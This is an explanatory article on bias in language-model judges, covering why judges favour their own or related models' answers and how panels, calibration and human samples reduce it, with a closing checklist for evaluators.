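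## What in an answer does the judge respond to?

Judges seem to respond partly to how predictable an answer is to them and partly to its style and layout. There is less evidence that they favour related models because they recognise the author, and telling a judge who wrote an answer does not consistently raise or lower the score. Predictability and style are hard to separate because a model's own habits of phrasing and layout are easy for it to predict.

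### Familiar text

When a language model reads a text, it gives each token a probability based on the words before it. The judge-side likelihood of an answer is usually the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose a user asks what to do about a sore throat, and one answer begins "Drink water" while another begins "Sip broth". The judge gives "Drink" a probability of 0.625 and "water" 0.4, but gives "Sip" only 0.125 and "broth" 0.5. The logarithms average −0.69 for "Drink water" and −1.39 for "Sip broth", which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 per word. "Drink water" is therefore twice as predictable to the judge, although it may be no better as advice.

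The real averages in *Who Judges Matters* are almost the same as those in this example. Answers from the judge's own family averaged −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families.

The idea that judges prefer familiar text is older than the research on model families. The summary evaluators that Liu and colleagues studied in 2023 scored text by its likelihood. A judge that gives its verdict in words doesn't score this way, but predictability might still influence it. *Who Judges Matters* cites three papers from 2024 on this point. Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to low perplexity, or high likelihood. Stureborg and colleagues linked familiarity to inconsistent judging, and Oi and colleagues linked likelihood to biased evaluation.

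*Who Judges Matters* used a regression predicting a candidate's odds of winning to test whether familiarity could also explain family preference. The coefficient for being related to the judge stayed between about 0.27 and 0.30 as candidate strength, answer length, task category and other controls were added. Adding likelihood to a similar model reduced the coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, which means that a related judge raised a candidate's odds of winning by about 12% instead of 35%. Likelihood helped unrelated candidates almost as much as related ones. An answer's odds of winning were about 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in its likelihood advantage over its opponent.

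#### Why 61% is not a causal share

The coefficient fell by 61%, but this doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. For one thing, coefficients in this kind of regression can change when researchers add a new variable, even one that has nothing to do with relatedness.

Suppose a candidate answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. An unrelated judge picks it 80% of the time on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones, or 50% overall. A related judge doubles the candidate's odds on both kinds, so it picks the candidate 89% and 33% of the time, or 61% overall. The odds ratio is 2 for each kind of question but only 1.57 for all questions together. Adding question difficulty to the regression would therefore raise the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.69, although both judges saw the same questions. Because adding a variable can raise the coefficient in this way, the true contribution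 of familiarity could be more or less than 61%.

A more serious problem is that a judge's preference for an answer and its ability to predict that answer may have the same cause. Suppose a developer's training data taught all its models to write under short headings and to rate such answers highly. One of these models, acting as judge, would find another's headings easy to predict and would also prefer them. But the preference would come from the training, so making the headings less predictable wouldn't remove it.

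The familiarity measure also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer, so some of the family preference that remains after the adjustment may reflect familiar text later in the answer.

#### Comparing equally familiar answers

Pombal and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation differently, but only for judges' preference for their own outputs. For each of nine judges with public weights, they sorted the outputs of all twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity. Within each group, they recalculated the rate at which the judge passed its own failed outputs, divided by the rate for unrelated models' failed outputs. If familiarity fully explained the preference, this ratio should be close to 1 among equally familiar texts.

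In the most familiar group, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on instruction following. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference on code. There was little sign of self-preference on medical conversations and none on instruction following.

Even the result for code has two weaknesses. The most familiar quarter of outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own text is probably among the most familiar in it, so the judge may still find its own code more familiar than the code it is compared with. The comparison also doesn't match the failures for difficulty, which explained part of the self-preference on code in some of the paper's other tests. Judges' own outputs rarely fall into the less familiar groups, so the estimates there are too imprecise to help. In one of those groups,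 the ratio for code was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

### Style and layout

In Li and colleagues' preference leakage experiments, judges favoured student models trained on the judges' own outputs. To test which features the judges responded to, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. The features were style (including tone and sentence rhythm), format (layout and punctuation) and wording (the choice and order of words). Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

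| Answers judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, removing either style or format cut the leakage score by almost half. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the text and the verdicts changed. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell by only about four points, and for GPT-4o and Llama there was little leakage to remove.

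The figures don't show how much each feature contributes. The three reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini are 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points, which add up to more than the original 17.5, so the rewrites must have removed some of the same things. Qwen also replaces part of each student's style with its own when it rewrites an answer, whatever the instruction. A useful control would be to have Qwen paraphrase the answers without removing any particular feature.

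In another test, paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards related models. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer and subtracted how often it wrongly chose the other answer. The difference was 17.8 points with the original answers and 18.7 with paraphrased ones. A paraphrase can leave headings and lists in place, which may be why the result changed so little.

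#### Why one measure of style found nothing

*Who Judges Matters* seems to contradict the rewriting experiment, because its measure of stylistic similarity didn't predict which answers judges preferred (p = 0.91). The paper converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and counted two texts as similar when their embeddings pointed in much the same direction.

An embedding of this kind mainly captures what a text is about. Advice to rest, drink water and see a doctor should get much the same numbers whether it is written as three bullet points or one sentence. According to the paper, its measure doesn't capture individual features such as lists, formatting marks or hedging. So judges could respond strongly to layout without this measure detecting it.

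Likelihood depends partly on layout, because the judge has to predict the tokens in a heading mark or a stock opening phrase. This may be why adding likelihood lowered the family coefficient and adding the embedding measure didn't. If so, the evidence on familiarity and the evidence on style partly reflect the same effect.

#### Length

Judges may also be more lenient towards long answers. Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's own outputs into four groups by length and calculated a self-preference ratio for each group. On programming problems, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest outputs and 5.32 for the longest. It rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on medical conversations and showed no clear trend on instruction following.

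The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. For code, the problem's difficulty may matter too, since hard problems often need long programs and can lead to subtler mistakes. Length doesn't seem to explain family preference in *Who Judges Matters*, where controlling for it barely changed the coefficient.

#### Taking the wording away

If judges favour their own outputs because of writing style, that preference should disappear when the outputs don't differ in writing style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models choose text instead of writing it. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections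 from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

A simple classifier could still identify the model behind 50.7% of selections, compared with 10% for guessing. But the judges didn't favour their own selections once the researchers had allowed for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. Among the eight judges that distinguished reasonably well between selections, the average advantage they gave their own was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

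The same calculation with all ten judges gave an advantage of 0.18 points. On each quality, the two extra judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between selections. Self-preference was not significant in a statistical model that included all ten judges and let the size of the advantage differ between them.

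This result fits the idea that judges respond to phrasing and layout, but doesn't prove it, because a list of story ingredients gives a judge little to assess and may have no clear standard of quality. The experiment also doesn't test family preference, because it counts the two Qwen models among the ten as unrelated.

### Does the judge recognise the author?

A judge might give an answer a higher mark because it recognises the answer as its own or a related model's. Panickssery and colleagues found some support for this. Self-preference rose when they trained judges to recognise their own writing. More recent evidence is mixed.

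Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges with public weights whether they had written each output, then grouped each judge's own outputs by its answer. The table shows the self-preference ratio for each group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Judge recognised its own output | Judge didn't recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
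| Instruction following | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

On code the difference is large, and judges were harsh on their own work when they didn't recognise it. But recognition may not be the cause. A judge may say it wrote a program because the code looks sound to it, and pass the program for the same reason. Its answer about authorship would then mostly reflect whether it approves of the code.

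#### Favour without recognition

Judges can also favour text without being able to identify its source. Li and colleagues tested whether three judges could recognise answers by the students they had trained, first one answer at a time and then in pairs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time in both tests.

| Judge | Accuracy with single answers | Accuracy with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
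| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

Gemini had the clearest preference for its own students but identified them at a rate close to chance. Llama scored well below chance with pairs, which would be unlikely if it were only guessing. It may have detected a difference between the students but misidentified which was its own, or the order of the answers may have influenced it.

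The students' answers did contain clues to which student wrote them. The researchers trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to tell the three students apart, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. BERT had some advantage over the judges, because it had learned from labelled examples and they had not.

These results are compatible if a judge responds to features of the text without connecting them to an author. For example, a judge trained to produce bullet points may prefer answers that use them, even without any information about their source. Explicitly recognising its own outputs may strengthen a judge's preference for them, but the results from the students show that a judge can favour related models without such recognition.

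Neither experiment asked a judge to identify answers by another model in its family. Researchers could test this by showing a judge texts from itself, a sibling model and several unrelated models, and asking which model wrote each text. If the judge often mistakes the sibling's text for its own, self-preference based on recognition could extend to the sibling. If the judge rarely makes that mistake but still favours the sibling, self-recognition would be a poor explanation for the preference.

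### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Researchers can separate the effect of an author's name from that of the writing by attaching different names to the same text. Any change in the judge's score must then come from the name, apart from random variation between runs.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 subjects, such as vaccination and international relations. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from one of three countries, an unspecified language model or one of the four models.

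When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. When a judge was told that it had written the statement, whether or not it actually had, agreement fell slightly for every model except o3-mini. The effect also depended on the subject. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral agreed more with statements attributed to itself (98.3%) than with the same statements attributed to other models (about 95%).

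The University of Zurich's public summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (2025), reports that the models trusted people slightly more than other AI systems, and that agreement sometimes disappeared completely once a source was given. That happened with some individual statements, but average agreement stayed high in most conditions.

One of those statements shows that naming an author can change a verdict without making the judge favour that author. Grok had written in support of Taiwan's independence, and DeepSeek gave the statement 50% agreement when it had no source. When DeepSeek was told that it had written the statement itself, it gave 0% agreement, on the grounds that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. The name seems to have changed what DeepSeek expected the text to say. These results may not carry over to ordinary judging, because agreement with a political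 statement is different from a mark for quality.

#### Reputation or self-preference?

Judges also respond to the reputation attached to a model's name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's texts with no names, true names and false names. Without names, each model mildly preferred its own text, and Gemini chose its own 45.3% of the time. With true names, Gemini chose its own text only 11.3% of the time. The score for Claude's text fell from 60% to 18.5% when it was labelled as Gemini's.

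The name "Claude" tended to raise an answer's score and the name "Gemini" tended to lower it, even when Gemini was the judge. If judges simply favoured their own names, Gemini would have given higher scores to answers labelled "Gemini". The pattern could look like self-preference in Claude and the opposite in Gemini, but both judges may have been responding to the same reputations.

In the second part of their story experiment, Chae and colleagues left out model names to keep reputations from affecting the scores. They told judges only that a selection was "your own selection" or from "another language model". They matched each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels, and used true and false labels for both. Calling a selection the judge's own raised the average score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, and all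 ten judges gave higher scores with that label. The selection's true source made no detectable difference.

This is clear evidence that a label alone can produce self-preference, at least on a task where quality is largely a matter of taste. It also shows that judges may treat all other models alike when the label gives them no reason to distinguish related models from unrelated ones.

#### The family's name on a file

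The closest test of whether judges respond to a family label uses current models. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) wrote four documents himself and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score their writing from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which named no author, a person, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all.

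A name such as "Claude" applies to both the judge and related models, so it doesn't identify which model wrote the text. The table shows how much higher each judge scored a document with the judge's own family name than the same document with the names of the two rivals.

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
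| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Article on chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The averages are tiny, and two of the three are negative. Claude's average combines large effects in opposite directions. Its published standard error of 0.02 describes how precisely the study measured the average for these four documents. If we treat the documents as a sample of all the texts Claude might judge, the standard error is about 0.30, so we can't conclude from the study whether Claude generally favours its family's name.

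Some of the apparent effects come from how a judge treats AI authors in general. Claude scored documents 0.28 points higher with a rival's name than with no name, and about 0.18 points higher with its own. Gemini scored documents lower with any AI label, but the drop was slightly smaller with its own. If the judge's own name were compared only with no name, Claude would therefore seem to favour its own family and Gemini to penalise its own, but the comparison with rivals' names suggests the reverse.

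How the judge receives the document also matters. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, adding Claude's name raised the average score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened the answer as an uploaded file, adding its name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. The file test was small and exploratory and used a different setup, but it suggests that a label's effect in one system may not predict its effect in another.

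In a second study, Popov used 90 documents written by language models and found some preference for the judge's own kind of text. The effect of the labels still varied from document to document.

None of these experiments told a judge that a text came from a specific related model, such as telling Claude Sonnet that Claude Haiku had written it. Such a test would need a comparison with an unrelated model of equal reputation, or the result could again reflect reputation. Labels can't explain a preference that appears when judges aren't told who wrote each answer, unless an answer names its own author.

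### Changing predictability while keeping quality fixed

*Who Judges Matters* proposes testing whether familiarity causes family preference by varying how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed. Li and colleagues came close to this when they removed style from answers, but for that comparison they report only how the leakage scores changed. We therefore can't tell whether the rewritten answers became less predictable to the judges, or whether people would have found them equally good.

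One design would use two judges and two versions of the same answer. Researchers would choose versions that people rate as equally good, with version 1 easier for judge A to predict and version 2 easier for judge B. Suppose A chooses version 1 in 58% of comparisons and B chooses it in 44%. A hidden difference in quality might make both judges favour the same version, but it wouldn't easily explain why each favours the version it can predict more easily.

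Researchers can check quality more strictly in code. They could rename variables or reorder lines that don't depend on one another, then run the program to confirm that it still passes and fails the same tests. The new names would have to be as clear as the old ones, since a judge could reasonably find confusing code harder to assess.

Researchers could then use the same method to test related models. They would rewrite a related model's answer and an unrelated model's answer until both were equally predictable to the judge, and check that their quality still matched. If the judge no longer favoured the related model, predictability or something that changed with it would explain the preference. If some preference remained, they could test layout separately, for example by adding the same headings to both answers. Almost any change to predictability also changes style, so the experiment would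 need several kinds of rewriting to show which of the two matters.

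## How much does family preference change results, and what reduces it?

Family preference can reverse the order of models that rank close together, but it is usually too small to put a clearly weaker model ahead of a better one. Using a panel of judges from several families reduces the effect. Human ratings can correct what remains if researchers collect enough of them for each model, but when the models are nearly equal, this saves little work compared with full human evaluation.

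### How far a ranking can move

*Who Judges Matters* compares other panels with a balanced one that has a judge from each of four model families. In the balanced panel, both candidates in a pair have a related judge, so the two preferences roughly cancel. When only one judge was related to a candidate, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

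Family preference probably explains only part of that figure, because any change of judges will alter some close verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%, the latter largely because Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. To isolate family preference, we would need a similar panel whose judges were unrelated to both candidates.

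The paper also compares its average same-family lift of 6.7 percentage points with the gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten on 7 May 2026. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. This shows only that the two are of similar size. A lift from a different test doesn't translate directly into leaderboard places, because AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length and measures them against one fixed opponent. The preference may also cancel out if two neighbouring models are both related to the judge.

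*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses real leaderboard data to estimate a same-family effect of 0.411 for a GPT-4 judge. If that number is in log-odds, the usual unit for models of pairwise comparisons, a GPT model that would otherwise win 50% of its comparisons would win about 60%. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't reduce the effect, because each new verdict has the same bias.

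#### Points gained and lost on HealthBench

Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference can shift scores on HealthBench, the medical test, by up to 10 points out of 100. After adjustment for general leniency, the largest upward shift was Gemma 3 4B's score for itself, 10.9 points above the reference. It also scored the two larger Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8 points above the reference, and GPT-5 12.5 points below it. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points above the reference.

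The published scores also allow an estimate of preference for related models. For each candidate, the table shows the average adjusted score from related judges, excluding the candidate itself, minus the average from unrelated judges. The reference score cancels out.

| Candidates' family | Average lift from related judges, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +3.4 |
| GPT | +1.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | +0.4 |
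| Qwen 3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 | −1.6 |

The average over all twelve candidates is about 0.9 points, less than half the median gap of 2.1 points between neighbours in the reference ranking. Most of the Gemma lift comes from one weak judge, Gemma 3 4B. Without it, the lift falls to about 0.5 points.

The GPT figure may not reflect favouritism either. The judge gpt-oss-120B scored GPT-5 at 2.0 points below the reference. This looks generous only because unrelated judges scored GPT-5 4.8 points below on average. The weaker judges pulled that average down, while the two Claude judges scored GPT-5 slightly above the reference.

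A single bad judge can still change a ranking. If we add Gemma 3 4B's deviations to the reference scores, GPT-5 drops from first place to fourth, behind gpt-oss-120B and the two larger Gemma models. GPT-5's own deviations would erase the 2.5-point lead that its relative gpt-oss-120B has over Qwen 3 235B in the reference scores.

### Diluting the preference with a panel

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single judge with a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that their panels of smaller models from different families did better than single large judges on six datasets.

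If a panel averages its judges' scores, the effect of a related judge shrinks in proportion to its share of the panel:

shift in the panel's score = lift × related judges ÷ all judges

A candidate with one related judge on a panel of four gains about 1.7 points if the lift is 6.7 points. If every candidate has one related judge, only the differences between their lifts matter. In *Who Judges Matters*, the largest lift was 8.4 points and the smallest 3.4, so a balanced panel of four would still give the family with the largest lift an advantage of about 1.3 points over the family with the smallest.

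In a majority vote, a related judge changes the outcome only when the other judges are evenly split. Suppose a panel has five judges, and the four unrelated ones choose independently at random between two answers. They split two against two 37.5% of the time, so if the fifth judge becomes 10 percentage points more likely to choose the related model's answer, that answer's chance of winning rises by 3.75 points. If each of the four unrelated judges instead has an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer, they split evenly only 15% of the time and the rise is 1.5 points.

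#### What a five-family vote did

Pombal and colleagues tested majority voting by a panel of five judges, each from a different model family, but measured only its effect on self-preference. The table gives each judge's self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench, first when judging alone and then under the panel's vote. The second column shows the share of each judge's own coding failures that the judges assessed with under 70% accuracy.

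| Panel member | Failures in hard-to-assess code | Ratio judging alone | Ratio under the panel's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 44% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32% | 1.03 | 0.41 |

The panel reduced GPT-5's ratio by almost four-fifths. Some of the remaining advantage may come from GPT-5's mistakes being subtler, because the panel's ratios tend to be higher for models whose failures are harder to assess. The ratios of 0.48 and 0.41 probably don't mean that the panel is biased against Llama and Gemma, whose failures are easier to spot. Recalculating the panel's ratio without GPT-5's vote would show how much of the 4.18 comes from GPT-5 itself.

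The panel made no clear difference on IFEval, the instruction-following test. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −1.49 to +0.69, so the change could be zero. The same is true of the other four changes.

The paper concludes that panels reduce self-preference mainly by including accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, different families, but its regression doesn't support this. The regression covers all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio for the panel's verdict. The coefficient for accuracy is also positive on both tests, so panels with more accurate members had higher average self-preference. GPT-5 probably accounts for much of this on LiveCodeBench, where it was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. The coefficient for the number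 of families is slightly positive on IFEval and indistinguishable from zero on LiveCodeBench.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

A panel dilutes a preference that only one member has, but it can't average away mistakes that its members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures the effect of those shared mistakes. Nine judges from seven families each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

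To calculate the effective size of a panel, we can ask how many independent judges would give an equally stable average. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of φ, the variance of the average of k judges is

variance = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] ÷ k

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

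The average correlation between judges in the study was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different families barely reduced the correlation between them. The average correlation was about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When the researcher kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

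The panel labelled 72.0% of the items correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. These results are consistent with the earlier success of panels, because Verga and colleagues compared theirs with the average judge. In the nine-judge study, the average member was right on about 67.5% of the first set, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by about 4.5 points on average. An evaluator also needs some items with known correct answers to find out which judge is best.

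Changing how the votes were weighted made little difference. Weighting the real judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to only 72.2%. A simulated panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94% on the first set of items. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

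*CARE* models each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and factors that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a reduction of up to 25% in aggregation error for this method. But judges' scores alone can't reveal a preference that all the judges share, so the method needs either human ratings or an assumption about what true quality looks like.

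Excluding related judges from each comparison may replace a small family preference with a larger error if it removes a strong judge and leaves weak ones. On HealthBench, the judges unrelated to GPT-5 included several weak ones that badly underrated it.

### Should an outsider check the judge's work?

An evaluator can have a second model review the judge's reasoning and give the final verdict, instead of polling a panel. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reviewer should come from a different family. The first model answered multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts chose a particular option. The reviewer then read the same question and the first model's reasoning before answering.

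The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. Each figure covers 200 questions.

| Model that answered, and reviewer | Claim about the majority | Claim about experts | Irrelevant remark | User's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, no reviewer | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, then Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
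| Qwen2.5 72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, then Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a reviewer from the same family is not enough. GPT-4o, which is from a different family, beat the same-family reviewer on three of the four cues, but its lead on irrelevant remarks was only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The other four reviewers from outside the family all did worse than the same-family reviewer when the cue mentioned the majority or experts.

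The comparison is also uneven because the related reviewer checked the small Qwen model's work, while the unrelated reviewers checked the large one's. To separate the effect of family, researchers would need a related and an unrelated reviewer of similar skill to check the same answers.

A greater difference in behaviour did not make a better reviewer either. By the researchers' measure, GPT-4o behaved about as much like Qwen as another member of the Qwen family would. Kimi-K2.5 differed most from the other models and was the worst reviewer on the first two cues, although it resisted those cues better than any other model when it answered alone.

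Unrelated reviewers had a clearer advantage on a task closer to ordinary judging, where the models chose between two answers after the user had stated a preference. The related reviewer reached 40.5% accuracy, and the five unrelated ones reached between 45.0% and 53.0%. But GPT-4o scored 58.5% judging alone, so replacing the judge with it would have worked better than reviewing the judge's verdicts. These experiments measure resistance to misleading cues, not whether a reviewer reduces family preference.

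### Changing the task or the instructions

The judging format seems to matter more than the wording of the instructions. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they scored one answer or marked it against separate criteria. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference, but those may be the difficult criteria that distinguish the best models.

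A judge's preference for its own answers can also depend on the content of the criteria. On HealthBench, the odds that a judge gave undeserved credit to its own answers, relative to other models' answers, were about twice as high for questions on medical emergencies as for those without a listed theme. They were over six times as high for questions on communication, though the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. No published work reports equivalent findings on format or content for related models.

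Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce a GPT-4 judge's bias towards models trained on GPT outputs. Without any remedy, the gap between the judge's errors in favour of related models and its other errors was 17.8 points. Contextual calibration, which adjusts the verdicts using a separate set of examples, reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce the bias, and the gap was larger with changed instructions (18.3 points) and with a method called auto-calibration (20.7 points).

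That is the largest reduction in the test, but Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and more than a third of the bias remained. The correction also depends on the examples used to calculate it. If they come from Vicuna and the judge later assesses a model with different tendencies, the correction may be too large or too small.

### Correcting the scores

We can correct for a judge's preference for related models by subtracting it from their scores, but the right amount to subtract varies by task. In *Who Judges Matters*, the average lift was 7.7 points on two collections of prompts and 3.9 points on WildBench. Subtracting 7.7 points on WildBench would leave related models' scores 3.8 points too low on average.

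*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* avoids borrowing an estimate from another test by fitting the bias and the ranking to the same comparisons. A simple version of such a model is

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + λ × (A related − B related)

"A related" is 1 if A belongs to the judge's family and 0 otherwise, and λ is the family preference. If GPT-4 is the only judge, a high λ and unusually strong GPT models produce the same verdicts. Telling them apart requires verdicts on the same candidates from an unrelated judge or from people. Even then, the estimate of λ won't include any preference that all the judges share.

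*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the judge's confidence instead. A judge is well calibrated if people prefer answer A in 70% of the cases where the judge is 70% confident in A. A judge that favours related models might be 70% confident in their answers when people prefer them only 60% of the time. Multicalibration, the method used in the paper, adjusts the confidence to be about right for many groups of comparisons at once, including those that involve the judge's family. The paper reports lower calibration error and better predictions of human preferences. Such a correction needs enough human verdicts on related models' answers, from comparisons similar to those it will later correct.

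#### Why each family needs its own human sample

Suppose people check a sample of answers and find that the judge passes a share t of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones. A standard correction for the judge's mistakes is

true share of good answers = (share the judge passes − f) ÷ (t − f)

In this invented example, the judge passes 90% of good answers from any model. It passes 40% of bad answers from a related model and 20% of bad answers from an unrelated one.

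| | Related model | Unrelated model | Related model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| Share the judge passes | 70% | 65.5% | +4.5 points |
| Corrected with f = 30% for both | 66.7% | 59.2% | +7.5 points |
| Corrected with a separate f for each | 60% | 65% | −5 points |

Using one average value of f for both models makes the result worse than no correction, because it leaves the judge's favouritism in place and then magnifies it by dividing by t − f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on MMLU-Pro in which sharing a correction between models reversed the result. It recommends checking both how good the judge is and how much its accuracy differs between the models. When t is close to f, the judge can hardly tell good answers from bad, and small errors in either number produce large errors in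 the corrected score.

Telling apart models with similar scores also takes many human marks. A simpler correction adds the average difference between the human and AI marks to each model's score. If people disagree with the judge on 20% of answers, about equally in each direction, an evaluator needs roughly 600 human marks per model to measure the gap between two models to within 5 points, and about 3,800 per model to measure it to within 2 points. Without the judge, measuring the gap to within 2 points would take about 4,800 human marks per model if the models pass around half the time, so the judge saves only a fifth of the human work.

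A better judge would save more human labels, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

### A checklist for evaluators

Five of these steps (4 to 8) follow recommendations in *Who Judges Matters*. The others follow from the problems described above.

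1. Use a program or answer key wherever one exists. If an AI judge is still necessary, give it the key.
2. Publish the exact version of each judge and its known links to the candidates, including any training data it produced for them.
3. Test each judge on examples with known answers, and prefer accurate judges to a long list of brands. Correct the agreement figure for chance, because a judge that always gives the most common verdict can still agree with the key fairly often.
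4. Use judges from at least three families, and don't let one candidate's family dominate the panel.
5. Show every pair of answers in both orders, and report how often the verdict changes.
6. Measure family preference by comparing different judges on the same candidate. Leave out each judge's own answers, and report the result with a confidence interval.
7. Where possible, record how probable each judge finds each answer. A large advantage for related models is a warning sign, though it doesn't prove favouritism.
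8. Recalculate the ranking with each judge family removed. If two models swap places, report them as too close to separate.
9. Calculate the panel's effective number of votes before treating a large majority as strong evidence.
10. Have people mark a random sample of answers from each candidate without knowing which model wrote them. If that costs too much, sample related and unrelated models separately.
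11. Publish the original scores alongside the corrected ones, and include the uncertainty of the correction in the final confidence intervals.
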